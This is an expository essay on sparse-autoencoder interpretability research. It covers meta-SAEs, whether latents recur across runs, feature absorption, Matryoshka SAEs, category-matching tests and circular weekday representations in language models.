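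A latent for Albert Einstein decomposed into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. As a test of whether such decompositions make sense in general, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, was given the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked which of five latents they belonged to. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

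However, the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. *Showing SAE Latents Are Not Atomic Using Meta-SAEs*, an online post by Bart, Michael and Patrick about the same work, gives strengths between 0.19 and 0.31 for the six parts of the Einstein latent. If the parts' directions are roughly perpendicular and all have length 1, they account for only about 37% of the squared length of the Einstein direction. The rest may well include something specific to Einstein.

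The experiment shows that latents share components systematically, which is hard to reconcile with a dictionary of independent atoms. But it doesn't identify the atoms, because the meta-SAE is itself an SAE whose size a researcher chose, and its latents closely resemble those of an ordinary SAE with 3,072 latents. Bart and colleagues say they wouldn't be surprised if meta-latents were no more atomic than the latents of an ordinary SAE of the same width.

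It is also unclear whether the components are types. The model might add a German feature to a scientist feature whenever Einstein comes up, or the decoder directions might be points in a continuous space of meanings, which the meta-SAE divides into regions just as an SAE divides activations. An informal experiment slightly supports separate components. Bart and colleagues found a combination of meta-latents that made GPT-2 favour French as Tokyo's language and the euro as its currency but still place the city in Japan, but they tried only three cities and didn't check what else the changes affected.

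The word "talk" is a more interesting example for grammatical types. In the dictionary of 24,576 latents, one latent covers the word and has a single meta-latent, for talking. In the next larger dictionary, that latent splits into several. The post lists six, including latents for "talk" as a noun, "talk" at the start of a sentence, and "talking" as an adjective in phrases such as "talking point". Each keeps the meta-latent for talking, and most add others, such as one for verbs used as nouns.

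We would expect this from a hierarchy of real types, which splits in a large dictionary even if nothing in the model is continuous. The example is therefore only weak evidence for discrete units. Bart and colleagues trained this meta-SAE on eight dictionaries together, so directions that recur across sizes were more common in its training data, and they suspect this is largely why the broad latent got its own meta-latent. A stronger test would be to train another large dictionary from a different starting point and check whether it divides "talk" the same way.

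### The same data from different random starts

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They then matched the latents in each pair one to one to maximize average similarity, once using the encoder directions and once using the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

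For an MLP layer of Pythia-160M, two dictionaries of 32,768 latents shared only 42% of their latents. With nine dictionaries, about 35% of the latents in each had no counterpart in any of the other eight. For Llama 3 8B, dictionaries of 131,000 latents shared 30%. The unshared latents were harder to interpret on average, but some were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.87 out of 1.

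The overlap between dictionaries rose with longer training and fell when the dictionary was larger or more latents were active per token. The drop with dictionary size fits poorly with the view that features are discrete units, since a larger dictionary should then come closer to listing them all. But larger dictionaries also contain more rare latents, which are trained on fewer examples.

These percentages don't hold for SAEs in general. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 and counted how often each latent came back. On average, a latent came back about 75% of the time, under a looser criterion that compares only decoder directions and lets several latents match the same one. Most latents came back either in nearly every run or in almost none. The table gives their results for several designs, all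 with 16,384 latents.

| SAE type | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Latents that return in at least 95% of runs | Latents that return in at most 5% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 91 | 85.6% | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
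| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work at several values of K. JumpReLU with 93 active latents and TopK with 80 explain the same share of the variance, but JumpReLU has more latents that recur across dictionaries. The trade-off that Gerasimov and colleagues see between stability and reconstruction therefore can't fully explain which latents recur. Recurrence depends on the SAE as well as on the language model.

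Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) report the opposite ranking in *Position*, a paper arguing that the field should prioritize consistency. On Pythia-160M, they found TopK and BatchTopK the most consistent designs. TopK scored 0.80, but this is the average cosine similarity between paired latents, not the share of latents that came back. They also chose the training settings that gave each design its highest consistency, and their ReLU dictionaries had many rarely active latents that lowered the average. The ranking of designs is thus unsettled, but common latents clearly return more reliably than rare ones. In the TopK dictionaries, average similarity rose from 0.51 for the rarest latents to 0.96 for the most common.

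Barez and colleagues summarise the field's results by saying that often fewer than half of the latents stay the same between dictionaries, though broader clusters of meaning may be more consistent. Bricken and colleagues saw some sign of this consistency in 2023, when they mapped the decoder directions from dictionaries of different sizes in two dimensions and found related latents close together.

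### How different cuts can pass as a match

A cosine similarity of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46°. Two unrelated directions in hundreds of dimensions are almost never that close, so few matches are due to chance. But two latents can match even when one is shifted relative to the other, as with the two sets of weekday latents half a step apart.

Comparing when the latents are active is a better check. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari et al., 2026) did this for Pythia-70M. With K = 64, about 64% of the latents in one dictionary had a match in both of the others. A latent's activations had a median correlation of 0.90 with those of its match, and a correlation of at most 0.03 with those of the second-best match. If the second dictionary had divided the same curve at points shifted by half a step, each latent would overlap about equally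 with two others. So the matched latents are mostly the same units, not different slices of the same curve.

They also found that latents with many close neighbours in their own dictionary are more likely to return. They had expected the reverse, since an SAE that tiles a continuous region could seemingly place its latents anywhere in that region. In pairs of one latent that returned and one that didn't, the returning latent had the closer neighbours 82% of the time.

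This is evidence against free tiling, at least where the latents are densest, but it isn't evidence that the model has sharp types there. Frequent words could keep the latents in the same places even if the space between them were continuous. One result suggests that vocabulary isn't the only cause. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, few latents recurred, although the network was still processing real words. Automatically written labels for those latents could still score well, so a convincing label doesn't guarantee that a latent will recur.

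### What the missing latents have in common

Unstable latents, those that rarely return in other runs, also matter less. When Gerasimov and colleagues removed random sets of latents, removing four times as many unstable latents as stable ones still did less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions, even though the unstable ones together were active more often. The labels of unstable latents mostly describe surface patterns, and 39% of them contain the word "substring", compared with 11% for stable latents. Longer training improves stability only up to a point. After 10 billion tokens, about 8% of latents still returned in almost no other run.

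The unstable latents of different SAEs span largely the same space, even though the individual latents differ. Directions taken from the unstable latents of one SAE approximated those of another well. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that SAEs often learn different axes for the same region of activation space. They cite *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* for the related argument that a concept with several dimensions has several equally valid sets of latents.

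This reply supports the continuous view most. If the model represents a concept as a position in a continuous space, there is no correct way to divide that space, so we should expect runs to disagree, and neither dictionary is wrong. But by the measure Gerasimov and colleagues use, unstable latents span about 60% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, compared with 80% for stable ones. A region of several hundred dimensions is far from a simple curve and has room for many unrelated things.

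Lim and colleagues regard their correlations as evidence against the shared-subspace explanation. But they measured those correlations only for latents that returned, while Gerasimov and colleagues use the shared subspace to explain the latents that didn't, so both could be right.

Simulations also show that latents can fail to return in another run even when every real feature is discrete. Gerasimov and colleagues built data from 100 features in 32 dimensions, each either absent or present at full strength. Eighty had their own directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the 80 in nearly every run, but a latent for one of the 20 had about a 25% chance of returning. In another simulation, Song and colleagues gave an SAE 160 latents for 80 real features. The dictionary matched the real features well (0.95), but two runs matched each other less closely (0.77) because several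 latents could represent the same feature equally well.

A latent's absence from a second dictionary is therefore weaker evidence against a type than it first seems. It also doesn't count against the possibility that later layers treat a continuous space as nearly discrete. The SAE's training loss includes nothing about those layers, so the SAE could divide the space differently from run to run even if the boundary they use stays the same.

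Researchers can also make dictionaries more stable after training. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and used the 16,384 most recurrent to initialize a new SAE. After brief training, it explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one, while a dictionary initialized from the least recurrent latents did much worse. This suggests that there is a large common core. But the extra training moved some latents towards less recurrent directions, presumably because these helped with reconstruction, so the common core doesn't capture everything in the activations.

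### Keeping general and specific latents together

Splitting becomes a problem for the discrete picture when the general latent disappears. If a dictionary has latents for full stops, commas and question marks but none for punctuation, it looks as though the model has no such type. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, argue that the training objective is to blame. Their alternative, named after Russian nesting dolls, trains several dictionaries inside one another. Leaving out a term that revives dead latents, the loss is

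$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{m \in M} \lVert x - \hat{x}_{m} \rVert^2$$

where $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents only. On Gemma 2 2B, the sizes in $M$ were 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. The first 2,048 latents have to reconstruct the activation as well as they can by themselves, which favours general ones. Later latents can then specialise without replacing them.

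In a simulation with a tree of on/off features, an ordinary SAE with exactly the right number of latents got the general features wrong, while the Matryoshka SAE recovered them. On Gemma, with 40 active latents on average, the Matryoshka SAE needed about one latent per letter to recognise a word's first letter, while BatchTopK needed three. The Matryoshka SAE's latents also had fewer components in common, as a meta-SAE explained 42% of the variance in their decoder directions, compared with 55% for BatchTopK. The Matryoshka SAE explained slightly less of the variance in the activations, 70% compared with 72%. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that the method doesn't remove every such problem.

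These results remove an objection to the discrete picture. We can no longer conclude from a missing "punctuation" latent that the model lacks the type, since training with a different objective may bring the latent back. But the results are not positive evidence for types, because a Matryoshka SAE could also cover a continuous space with a few broad pieces followed by many narrow ones. The researcher also chooses the number of levels. Bussmann and colleagues tried three, five and ten, found that each had different trade-offs, and concluded that the exact number wasn't critical.

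### Useful without being unique

Paulo and Belrose draw the more modest conclusion that an SAE usefully divides up activation space but does not list the features the model truly uses. Leask and colleagues similarly advise researchers to try several dictionary sizes and choose the one that suits the task. Even if a dictionary's boundaries are arbitrary, it can help researchers find where a model represents base64, for example.

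Song and colleagues object that usefulness depends on consistency. If latents change from run to run, researchers have to label each new dictionary from scratch, and nobody else can reproduce an explanation built on them. This is a fair objection to relying on a single dictionary, but it applies much less to the common latents, most of which reappear in other runs.

The usefulness of SAEs is equally compatible with latents that match real types in the model and latents that divide its activations arbitrarily. Anyone who defends SAEs only as useful therefore can't infer on that basis that the model has a plural-noun type because the dictionary has a plural-noun latent. That inference needs evidence from outside the dictionary, such as a comparison with labelled nouns or a change in the model's output.

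## Checks against labelled categories

Anyone who knows English can mark the plural nouns in a text, so we can apply the category-match criterion to a "plural noun" latent by checking whether it is active on all of those nouns and on nothing else.

### Precision and recall of a latent

For a latent used as a type detector, precision is the share of its activations that fall on members of the category, and recall is the share of members on which it is active. F1 is low if either one is low:

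$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Suppose a text has 10,000 tokens, of which 500 are plural nouns. Someone who read only a few examples might label any of these four latents "plural noun":

| What the latent responds to | Active on plural nouns | Active on other tokens | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plural animals | 100 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
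| Words ending in "s" | 450 | 450 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| All nouns | 500 | 1,500 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Plural nouns except "years", "days" and other very common ones | 400 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

Plain accuracy would hide these differences, since a latent that never activates classifies 95% of the tokens correctly. The last latent has the best F1 but the strangest rule, because "years" is as clearly plural as any noun. Real dictionaries contain latents with this kind of exception.

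### The latent that misses "short"

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, chose a category with no borderline cases, the first letter of a word. They showed Gemma 2 2B a few words with their first letters, then asked for the first letter of another word, such as "dog". They trained a linear probe for each letter of the alphabet on the activations at that last word. Then they searched each Gemma Scope dictionary for the latent whose encoder direction was most similar to the probe's.

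One or two latents stood out for most letters, but no dictionary's latents matched the probes in average F1. Dictionaries with few active latents per token tended to have first-letter latents with high precision and low recall, while those with many tended to have the reverse. Part of the mismatch therefore depends on how sparse the researcher chooses to make the SAE.

In one dictionary of about 16,000 latents for layer 3, latent 6510 seems to mean "starts with S", with an F1 of 0.81. It is active on most words that begin with S but not on "short", although the probe classifies "short" correctly and the model can spell it. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of the word such as "short" and "SHORT", is active instead.

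Latent 1085 supplies the missing information. Its direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's, but it activates about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of the S direction. When Chanin and colleagues set latent 1085 to zero, the correct letter's logit fell by more than 6 relative to the average of the other letters. Setting any other latent to zero changed this difference by less than 0.5. After they removed the S component from latent 1085, setting the latent to zero no longer had a significant effect.

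They call this feature absorption: a general latent fails to fire on cases that a more specific latent has taken over.

First-letter latents can still be useful for changing the model's answers. In layers 7 to 9, Chanin and colleagues turned off the latent for a word's true first letter and set the latent for another letter to its usual strength. With the best dictionaries, this often changed the model's answer to the new letter. The edit worked completely for some words and had no effect on others. Absorption could explain the failures, since turning off the general latent does nothing if a more specific latent encodes the letter.

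### How common absorption is

Chanin and colleagues had to separate absorption from ordinary feature splitting. One layer-0 dictionary, for example, has one latent for capital L and another for lower-case l, and a classifier that uses both has an F1 about 0.08 higher than one that uses either alone. They therefore count a latent as part of a letter's set if adding it raises F1 by more than 0.03. A word then counts as absorbed if it meets three conditions:

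- The probe recognises its first letter, but every latent in the letter's set is inactive.
- Deleting one other latent damages the model's answer by at least 1.0 more than deleting any other.
- That latent's direction has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe.

The absorption rate is the number of such words divided by the number of words that the probe correctly assigns to the letter. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public SAEs for Gemma and their own SAEs for two other small models. The rate was higher in larger and sparser dictionaries, varied widely between letters, and showed no obvious trend across layers.

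These rates are probably underestimates, because the test doesn't count words for which several latents together represent the letter, or words on which the general latent is still weakly active. The test also stops working after layer 17, because by then attention has moved the information about the letter to the position where the model gives its answer.

### Why the sparsity penalty creates exceptions

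Absorption occurs because it lets an SAE rebuild the same activation with less total activity. Suppose the model has a direction $p$ for "starts with S" and a perpendicular direction $c$ for "short", both of length 1. Every "short" starts with S, so $c$ never occurs without $p$. Chanin and colleagues consider an SAE with these two latents:

| Latent | Encoder direction | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
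| 1, "starts with S" | $p - \delta c$ | $p$ |
| 2, "short" | $c$ | $c + \delta p$ |

The number $\delta$ sets the degree of absorption, from 0 to 1. For a word such as "sun", the activation is $p$, so latent 1 is active at strength 1 and latent 2 is off. For "short", the activation is $p + c$. Latent 1 is then active at $1 - \delta$ and latent 2 at 1, which gives the reconstruction

$$(1-\delta)\,p + (c + \delta p) = p + c$$

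The reconstruction is exact for every $\delta$, but the two strengths add up to $2 - \delta$. The L1 penalty is therefore smallest at $\delta = 1$, where latent 1 does not activate on "short". This assumes that the second decoder direction can grow longer. If every decoder direction must have length 1, the total still falls, from 2 to 1.41. A penalty on the number of active latents is also smallest under full absorption, which needs one latent instead of two.

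Training produced the same result in a toy model with four perpendicular features, each either absent or present at strength 1. When the features occurred independently, an SAE with four latents recovered all of them. Chanin and colleagues then made feature 1 occur only together with feature 0. The latent for feature 0 stopped firing whenever feature 1 was present, and the latent for feature 1 added both features' directions to the reconstruction. A BatchTopK SAE, which has no L1 penalty, did the same on a slightly larger set of features.

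In one variant, feature 1 occurred without feature 0 in 5% of its appearances. In the examples Chanin and colleagues give, the latent for feature 0 had a strength of 1.00 when that feature was alone and 0.67 when both were present. The latent's strength varied even though the underlying features were strictly on/off, so a graded latent is weaker evidence for a graded feature than it seems.

### What absorption means for types

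Types form hierarchies. Tuesday is a weekday, and the names of weekdays are nouns. At each level, the SAE can reduce its activity by leaving the general latent silent when a more specific one fires. This probably affects common subtypes most, since they are the most likely to have their own latents. A "noun" latent could therefore miss some of the most common nouns.

A missed word is therefore poor evidence that the model lacks the type. For "short", the S direction was present and later layers used it, but it came from a different latent. The model may well have a single unit for "starts with S", namely a direction, even though no single latent in the dictionary tracks it.

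The words a latent misses can help distinguish the explanations. If "plural noun" is a continuous region, a latent should mostly miss borderline cases such as "police" and "scissors". If absorption is responsible, the latent should also miss clear cases such as "years", and another latent should supply the plural direction for those words. A Matryoshka SAE would make this test fairer, because its general latents are less prone to absorption.

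### Harmful intent: one latent, twenty latents or a direction

When several latents share a category, a k-sparse probe can combine $k$ of them, while a dense probe uses every number in the activation. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared the two on detecting prompts in which a user wants help with something harmful, a much vaguer category than first letters.

The experiment used layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, with 4,046 training prompts. Jailbreaks, wordings meant to get around a model's safety training, disguised some of the harmful prompts. Some harmless prompts contained harmful text but only asked for something like its word count. Another 3,850 prompts, from different datasets and with different disguises, tested whether the probes would generalise.

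The dense probe's AUROC (the chance that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one) was 1.0 on the training prompts and above 0.99 on the new kinds of prompt. A single latent could not fit the training set. Five or more latents closed most of the gap to the dense probe. About 20 could fit the training set and handle similar prompts, but they did clearly worse than the dense probe on the new kinds. Training the SAE further on chat data closed about half of that gap.

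The SAE's reconstructions had also lost some of the relevant information, so the choice of latents was not the only problem. When Smith and colleagues trained a dense probe on the full reconstructions, it scored 0.048 lower on the new kinds of prompt than one trained on the original activations.

They offer several explanations. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few features, and it also depends on the labellers' judgement. The SAE may have failed to learn the features that matter, or it may have learned them along with misleading cues, in which case nothing makes a sparse probe select the right ones.

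The result is good evidence that these dictionaries have no clean latent for harmful intent. It is much weaker evidence about types such as plural noun, which have clearer membership and simpler rules. Absorption could also make one latent fail where twenty succeed, even if the model had a discrete type. The dense probe's success doesn't show that the model has a discrete "harmful" type, since a linear probe can also divide a continuous scale.

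Single latents do better on some other categories. For each of many labelled datasets, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) individually tested the 128 most promising latents from an SAE with about 131,000. The best latent for predicting whether a historical figure is male activates on references to women, so its inactivity indicates a man. Other latents seemed unrelated to the category they predicted. According to Smith and colleagues, the same study found that SAE probes work better on simple categories with one highly relevant latent. The study also found a latent that predicted whether sentences were grammatical about as accurately as the dataset's own labels, which contained many errors.

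Latents can also expose a flaw in a labelled dataset. Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts in an early dataset seemed to respond to question marks, and only the harmless prompts contained questions. A high score against labels may therefore reflect how researchers collected the examples.

### Reasoning latents that follow words

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, checked claims about "reasoning" latents for this kind of mistake. Researchers usually find such latents by comparing text in which a model reasons step by step with text in which it does not. But reasoning text also contains more words such as "wait", "but" and "let".

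Ma and colleagues took the 100 latents that best separated reasoning text from non-reasoning text and found the words on which each was most active. They then inserted a few of those words into non-reasoning text. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, between 45% and 90% of the latents became active.

The remaining latents needed more than a few words to activate. A language model wrote text that contained no reasoning but still activated the latent, a failure of precision. It also paraphrased reasoning passages so that they kept their meaning but no longer activated the latent, a failure of recall. No latent passed all the tests.

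Ma and colleagues give a mathematical reason why sparsity might favour such cues. Suppose reasoning text always has a "wait" direction at strength 1, plus other content of about the same total length spread over 100 perpendicular directions, each with a typical strength of 0.1. If the decoder directions are perpendicular, the L1 penalty subtracts $\lambda/2$ from the size of every strength and sets those smaller than $\lambda/2$ to zero. With $\lambda = 0.6$, "wait" keeps a strength of 0.7. The other strengths stay nonzero only if they are more than three standard deviations from zero, which happens about 0.3% of the time.

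This differs from absorption because it requires no hierarchy, only a category that takes many forms and has one reliable cue. It is a simplified model of sparse coding and does not describe how real SAEs learn their directions. The experiments are stronger evidence, though their criteria are strict. They show that a latent can separate two sets of texts well and still have the wrong name, but they do not show that the model lacks an internal representation of reasoning.

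Grammatical types seem less prone to this problem than reasoning, because they vary less between uses. But a "plural noun" latent might respond to nearby words such as "many", so it is worth testing in the same way.

### Singular and plural

*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) studies grammatical number in Pythia-70M, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. It uses pairs of sentence openings that differ only in the number of one noun, such as "The man in the park" and "The men in the park". It measures the model's preference for singular over plural verbs across 367 verb pairs, such as "is" and "are". Its score, $B$, gives more weight to likely verbs and penalises changes that affect more than number.

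To test a latent, they took its value from the singular sentence and put it into the plural one. The effect is the share of the difference between the two sentences that this swap removes:

$$\text{effect} = \frac{B(\text{plural, after swap}) - B(\text{plural})}{B(\text{singular}) - B(\text{plural})}$$

An effect of 1 means that the plural sentence now leads to singular verbs as strongly as the singular sentence does. The experiment also included the opposite swap, from plural to singular. The table gives results for Matryoshka SAEs trained on the embedding layer, which assigns each vocabulary item a fixed vector before the model considers any context. The noun whose number changes is in bold.

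| Model | Sentence opening | Latents with an effect of at least 0.2 | Strongest latent, making a plural singular | Same latent, making a singular plural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | The **men** in the park | 8 | 0.63 | 0.26 |
| Pythia-70M | The **men** that the dog sees | 8 | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| Pythia-70M | The man that the **dogs** | 7 | 0.74 | 0.19 |
| Gemma 2 2B | The **men** in the park | 1 | 0.47 | 0.25 |
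| Gemma 2 2B | The **men** that the dog sees | 3 | 0.56 | 0.26 |
| Gemma 2 2B | The man that the **dogs** | 2 | 1.10 | 0.37 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | The **men** in the park | 2 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | The **men** that the dog sees | 2 | 0.46 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | The man that the **dogs** | 3 | 0.88 | 0.96 |

In each of the larger models, one latent had the strongest effect for all three kinds of sentence. This is among the best evidence for a latent that works as a grammatical type, because the latent separates singular from plural nouns and changing it changes the verb. But Solinsky and Pakhomov did not measure precision and recall over all plural nouns, so the latent could still have exceptions.

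Pythia has several latents for plural nouns, each most active on nouns with a different kind of meaning. One is most active on people and organisations, such as "women", "soldiers" and "companies", another on objects, such as "lamps" and "trucks", and a third on art, religion and learning, such as "poems", "saints" and "museums". It looks like the plural type has split into subtypes.

The division may come from the SAE rather than the model. Solinsky and Pakhomov found two plural latents in the first MLP layer with almost identical effects on every later latent in their analysis, and suspect that the SAE split a single feature. In the embedding layer, the effects of Pythia's eight latents for "The men that the dog sees" also sum to 3.6, although together they can't remove more than roughly the whole difference. Either their directions overlap, so that removing one also removes part of the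 others, or the model responds very steeply to the first loss of plural information. A shared plural direction would explain the overlap.

In the last two columns of the table, removing plurality works much better than adding it in Pythia and Gemma, while adding it works better in Llama. If the verb preference depended linearly on the latent, both swaps would work equally well. The difference suggests that later layers respond nonlinearly to the latent, although the penalties in the score may contribute to the asymmetry. Two endpoints are not enough to determine whether there is a sharp boundary between them.

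Solinsky and Pakhomov conclude that the models mark plurals and treat the singular as a default. Of the latents they found in the embedding layers, only one, in Llama, was active on singulars. Their conclusion matches a long-standing view of number in linguistics, but sparsity could produce the same pattern. Singular nouns are usually more common than plural ones, so a dictionary needs fewer active latents if it marks only the plurals, even if the model represents both in the same way.

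Comparing latents with labelled words can also mislead when a latent describes something other than the current word. One attention latent in Pythia is active throughout the clause after a plural subject, as in "The birds that he's out in the woods looking for", even on words that are not plural nouns. A test against each word's label would count these activations as errors, but the latent keeps the subject's number available for a later verb. A latent's effect also does not reveal which noun it tracks. Another latent strongly promoted plural verbs when Solinsky and Pakhomov set it by hand at the end of "The man that the dog sees", but in ordinary use it followed the number of "dog" instead of "man".

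The evidence for a general type is better for verbs. The tokens that one latent promotes most include plural verbs in English ("are", "have"), French ("sont"), Portuguese ("são") and Italian ("hanno"), so it apparently represents something more general than a list of English words. By contrast, one latent in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* is most active on the English phrase "living room" and does not respond to French.

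### Parts of speech and kinds of entity

Parts of speech form a larger system than number, which has only two values in English. Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026), in *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, found that a word's part of speech is easy to recover from SAE activations. A compact group of latents supports each category, so latents and categories do not match one to one. The groups stay stable on new data, and memorising which words belong to which category does not fully explain the result.

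This is a success for the dictionary as a whole but not for single latents as types. The groups for related categories overlap, which could be because discrete types form a hierarchy and related categories share a more general latent, or because the space is continuous and one latent covers the area where two categories meet. Bondielli and colleagues also found large differences between open classes, such as nouns, which readily take new members, and closed classes, such as prepositions, which rarely do. A closed class has few words, so a few word-specific latents could cover most of it without any general type.

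Sun and colleagues' study of dense latents suggests that some of the divisions are broader than those of a grammar. They tested how well groups of part-of-speech tags predict when a latent is active. A group for meaningful words and one that combined nouns with proper nouns predicted the latents better than articles, prepositions or conjunctions did. The noun group included both singular and plural nouns, so a latent could match it well while carrying no information about number.

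*Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) found latents in Gemma models that respond, at the last token of a name, to whether the model can recall facts about the entity. Strengthening a "known entity" latent in a question about a made-up athlete made the model more likely to invent an answer, so the latent influences the model's answers as well as matching a label. But "known" is not a type like "city" or "person", since a model can recall facts about some cities and people but not others.

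Fereidouni and colleagues come closer to testing entity types, since they included named-entity categories when they compared activation strengths. But a latent that is active on only a few cities would also score highly in their comparison, so their results do not establish that a general "city" latent exists.

### Data types in code

Programming languages should allow the cleanest test, because a compiler or type checker can supply the correct label. SAEs find some categories in code. Smith and colleagues mention "is a regex" (a pattern for searching text) as a simple concept that SAEs probably capture easily, and Bricken and colleagues describe a latent that responds to base64, another recognisable format.

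A model can recognize a regex or a base64 string from its characters, but it often can't recognize a variable's type that way. In Python, `x = 5` makes `x` an integer and `x = "5"` makes it a string. Fifty lines later, `x` is the same token in both cases, so the model has to carry the type forward from the assignment. A latent for regexes is therefore weak evidence that the model has a type for string variables.

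A fair test would compare the latents at the later `x` in pairs of programs that are identical except for the assignment. It should also vary the variable's name and value, so that a latent for quotation marks or the digit 5 isn't mistaken for a type latent. Python also allows a test for absorption, because every Boolean value counts as an integer. If an "integer" latent is active on ordinary integers but inactive on `True`, the model may still represent `True` as an integer through the more specific Boolean latent. Removing the integer direction from that latent, as Chanin and colleagues did with the S direction in "short", would show whether later layers use that direction.

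## Studies of concepts that vary continuously

Real language models contain something close to the made-up circle of weekdays used as an example so far. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) found the weekdays arranged in a circle, in calendar order, inside GPT-2 and the open model Mistral 7B. They also found circles for the months, and one in GPT-2 for the years of the twentieth century. The circles contradict the claim that each feature is a single direction, but not the claim that a model adds features together. Debate about the paper, which first appeared in 2024, led researchers to separate these two claims within the linear representation hypothesis.

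### Features that don't reduce to single directions

A feature with several dimensions is only interesting if it isn't a bundle of simpler features. Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits its coordinates into two parts, $a$ and $b$, that meet either of these conditions:

- The parts are statistically independent, so $p(a,b) = p(a)\,p(b)$. Their example is the latitude and longitude of places.
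- The feature is a mixture. On some share $w$ of the inputs $b$ is zero and only $a$ varies, and the remaining inputs never overlap with these. Their example is "breed of dog" when each breed has its own axis.

The second condition matters for types because dog breeds, a set of exclusive categories, count as a mixture of simpler features under the definition. Read literally, the definition would also make seven exact weekday points a mixture, since the plane can be rotated so that two of the points lie on the line $b = 0$ and the other five lie off it.

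Real activations scatter around such points, so Engels and colleagues measure degrees of reducibility. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fits in a narrow band around a line, and the separability index is the smallest mutual information between the two coordinates over all rotations. GPT-2's weekdays have a mixture index of 0.475 and a separability index of 0.95 bits, which makes them less reducible than most groups of latents. But the mixture index barely distinguishes seven types from a continuum, since with the same band width it would be 0.29 for seven exact points at the corners of a heptagon and 0.22 for an unbroken circle.

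Engels and colleagues found the circles with SAEs. The sparsity penalty favours covering a circle with many similar latents, so they grouped latents by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and inspected the results. Among 1,000 groups in GPT-2, the three circles ranked 9th, 15th and 28th on a score combining both indices. Combining the indices differently put one of the three at 105th. They don't know why they found so few interpretable cases. There may be few to find, or most may have more than two dimensions.

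### Changing the day inside the model

"Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear" tests whether models use their circular representations of weekdays and months, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". Llama 3 8B answered 29 of 49 weekday questions and 143 of 144 month questions correctly, and Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125. GPT-2 answered only 8 and 10 although it has the circles too, so a model can evidently have such a structure without being able to calculate with it.

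For the intervention, they trained a linear probe to map the activation at the day's token to a point on a circle:

$$\text{circle}(\alpha) = \left(\cos\frac{2\pi\alpha}{7},\ \sin\frac{2\pi\alpha}{7}\right)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the day's number, from 0 to 6. They then moved the point to another day and set the rest of the activation to its average over all prompts, so that only the position on the circle indicated the day. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day. The intervention stopped working around layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the day to the last token.

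Intervening on the plane found by grouping SAE latents also worked. In layer 8 of Mistral, it put the new answer's logit ahead by 2.01 on average, compared with 2.58 for a probe trained directly on that layer. In layer 6, without retraining, the SAE plane still gave a lead of 2.32, while the layer 8 probe gave none. So a group of latents can match something the model uses even if no single latent in the group does.

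In another experiment, they placed the point at 2,100 positions inside and outside the circle and recorded which day had the highest logit at each position. That day depended mainly on the angle. A map of these results always has sharp edges between regions because it records only one day per position, so it can't show whether the logits themselves change abruptly at those edges.

### What lies between Monday and Tuesday

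Engels and colleagues found that activations for the weekdays in ordinary text form seven clusters at the corners of a heptagon, with nothing between them. To look for positions in between, they wrote phrases such as "very late on Monday" and "very early on Tuesday". In layer 30 of Mistral, the activations for each day shifted towards the next day when the phrase said "late" and towards the previous day when it said "early". This is decent evidence that the model can represent more than seven positions. But they only plotted these activations, so we don't know whether the difference between a late Monday and an early one affects how the model counts days.

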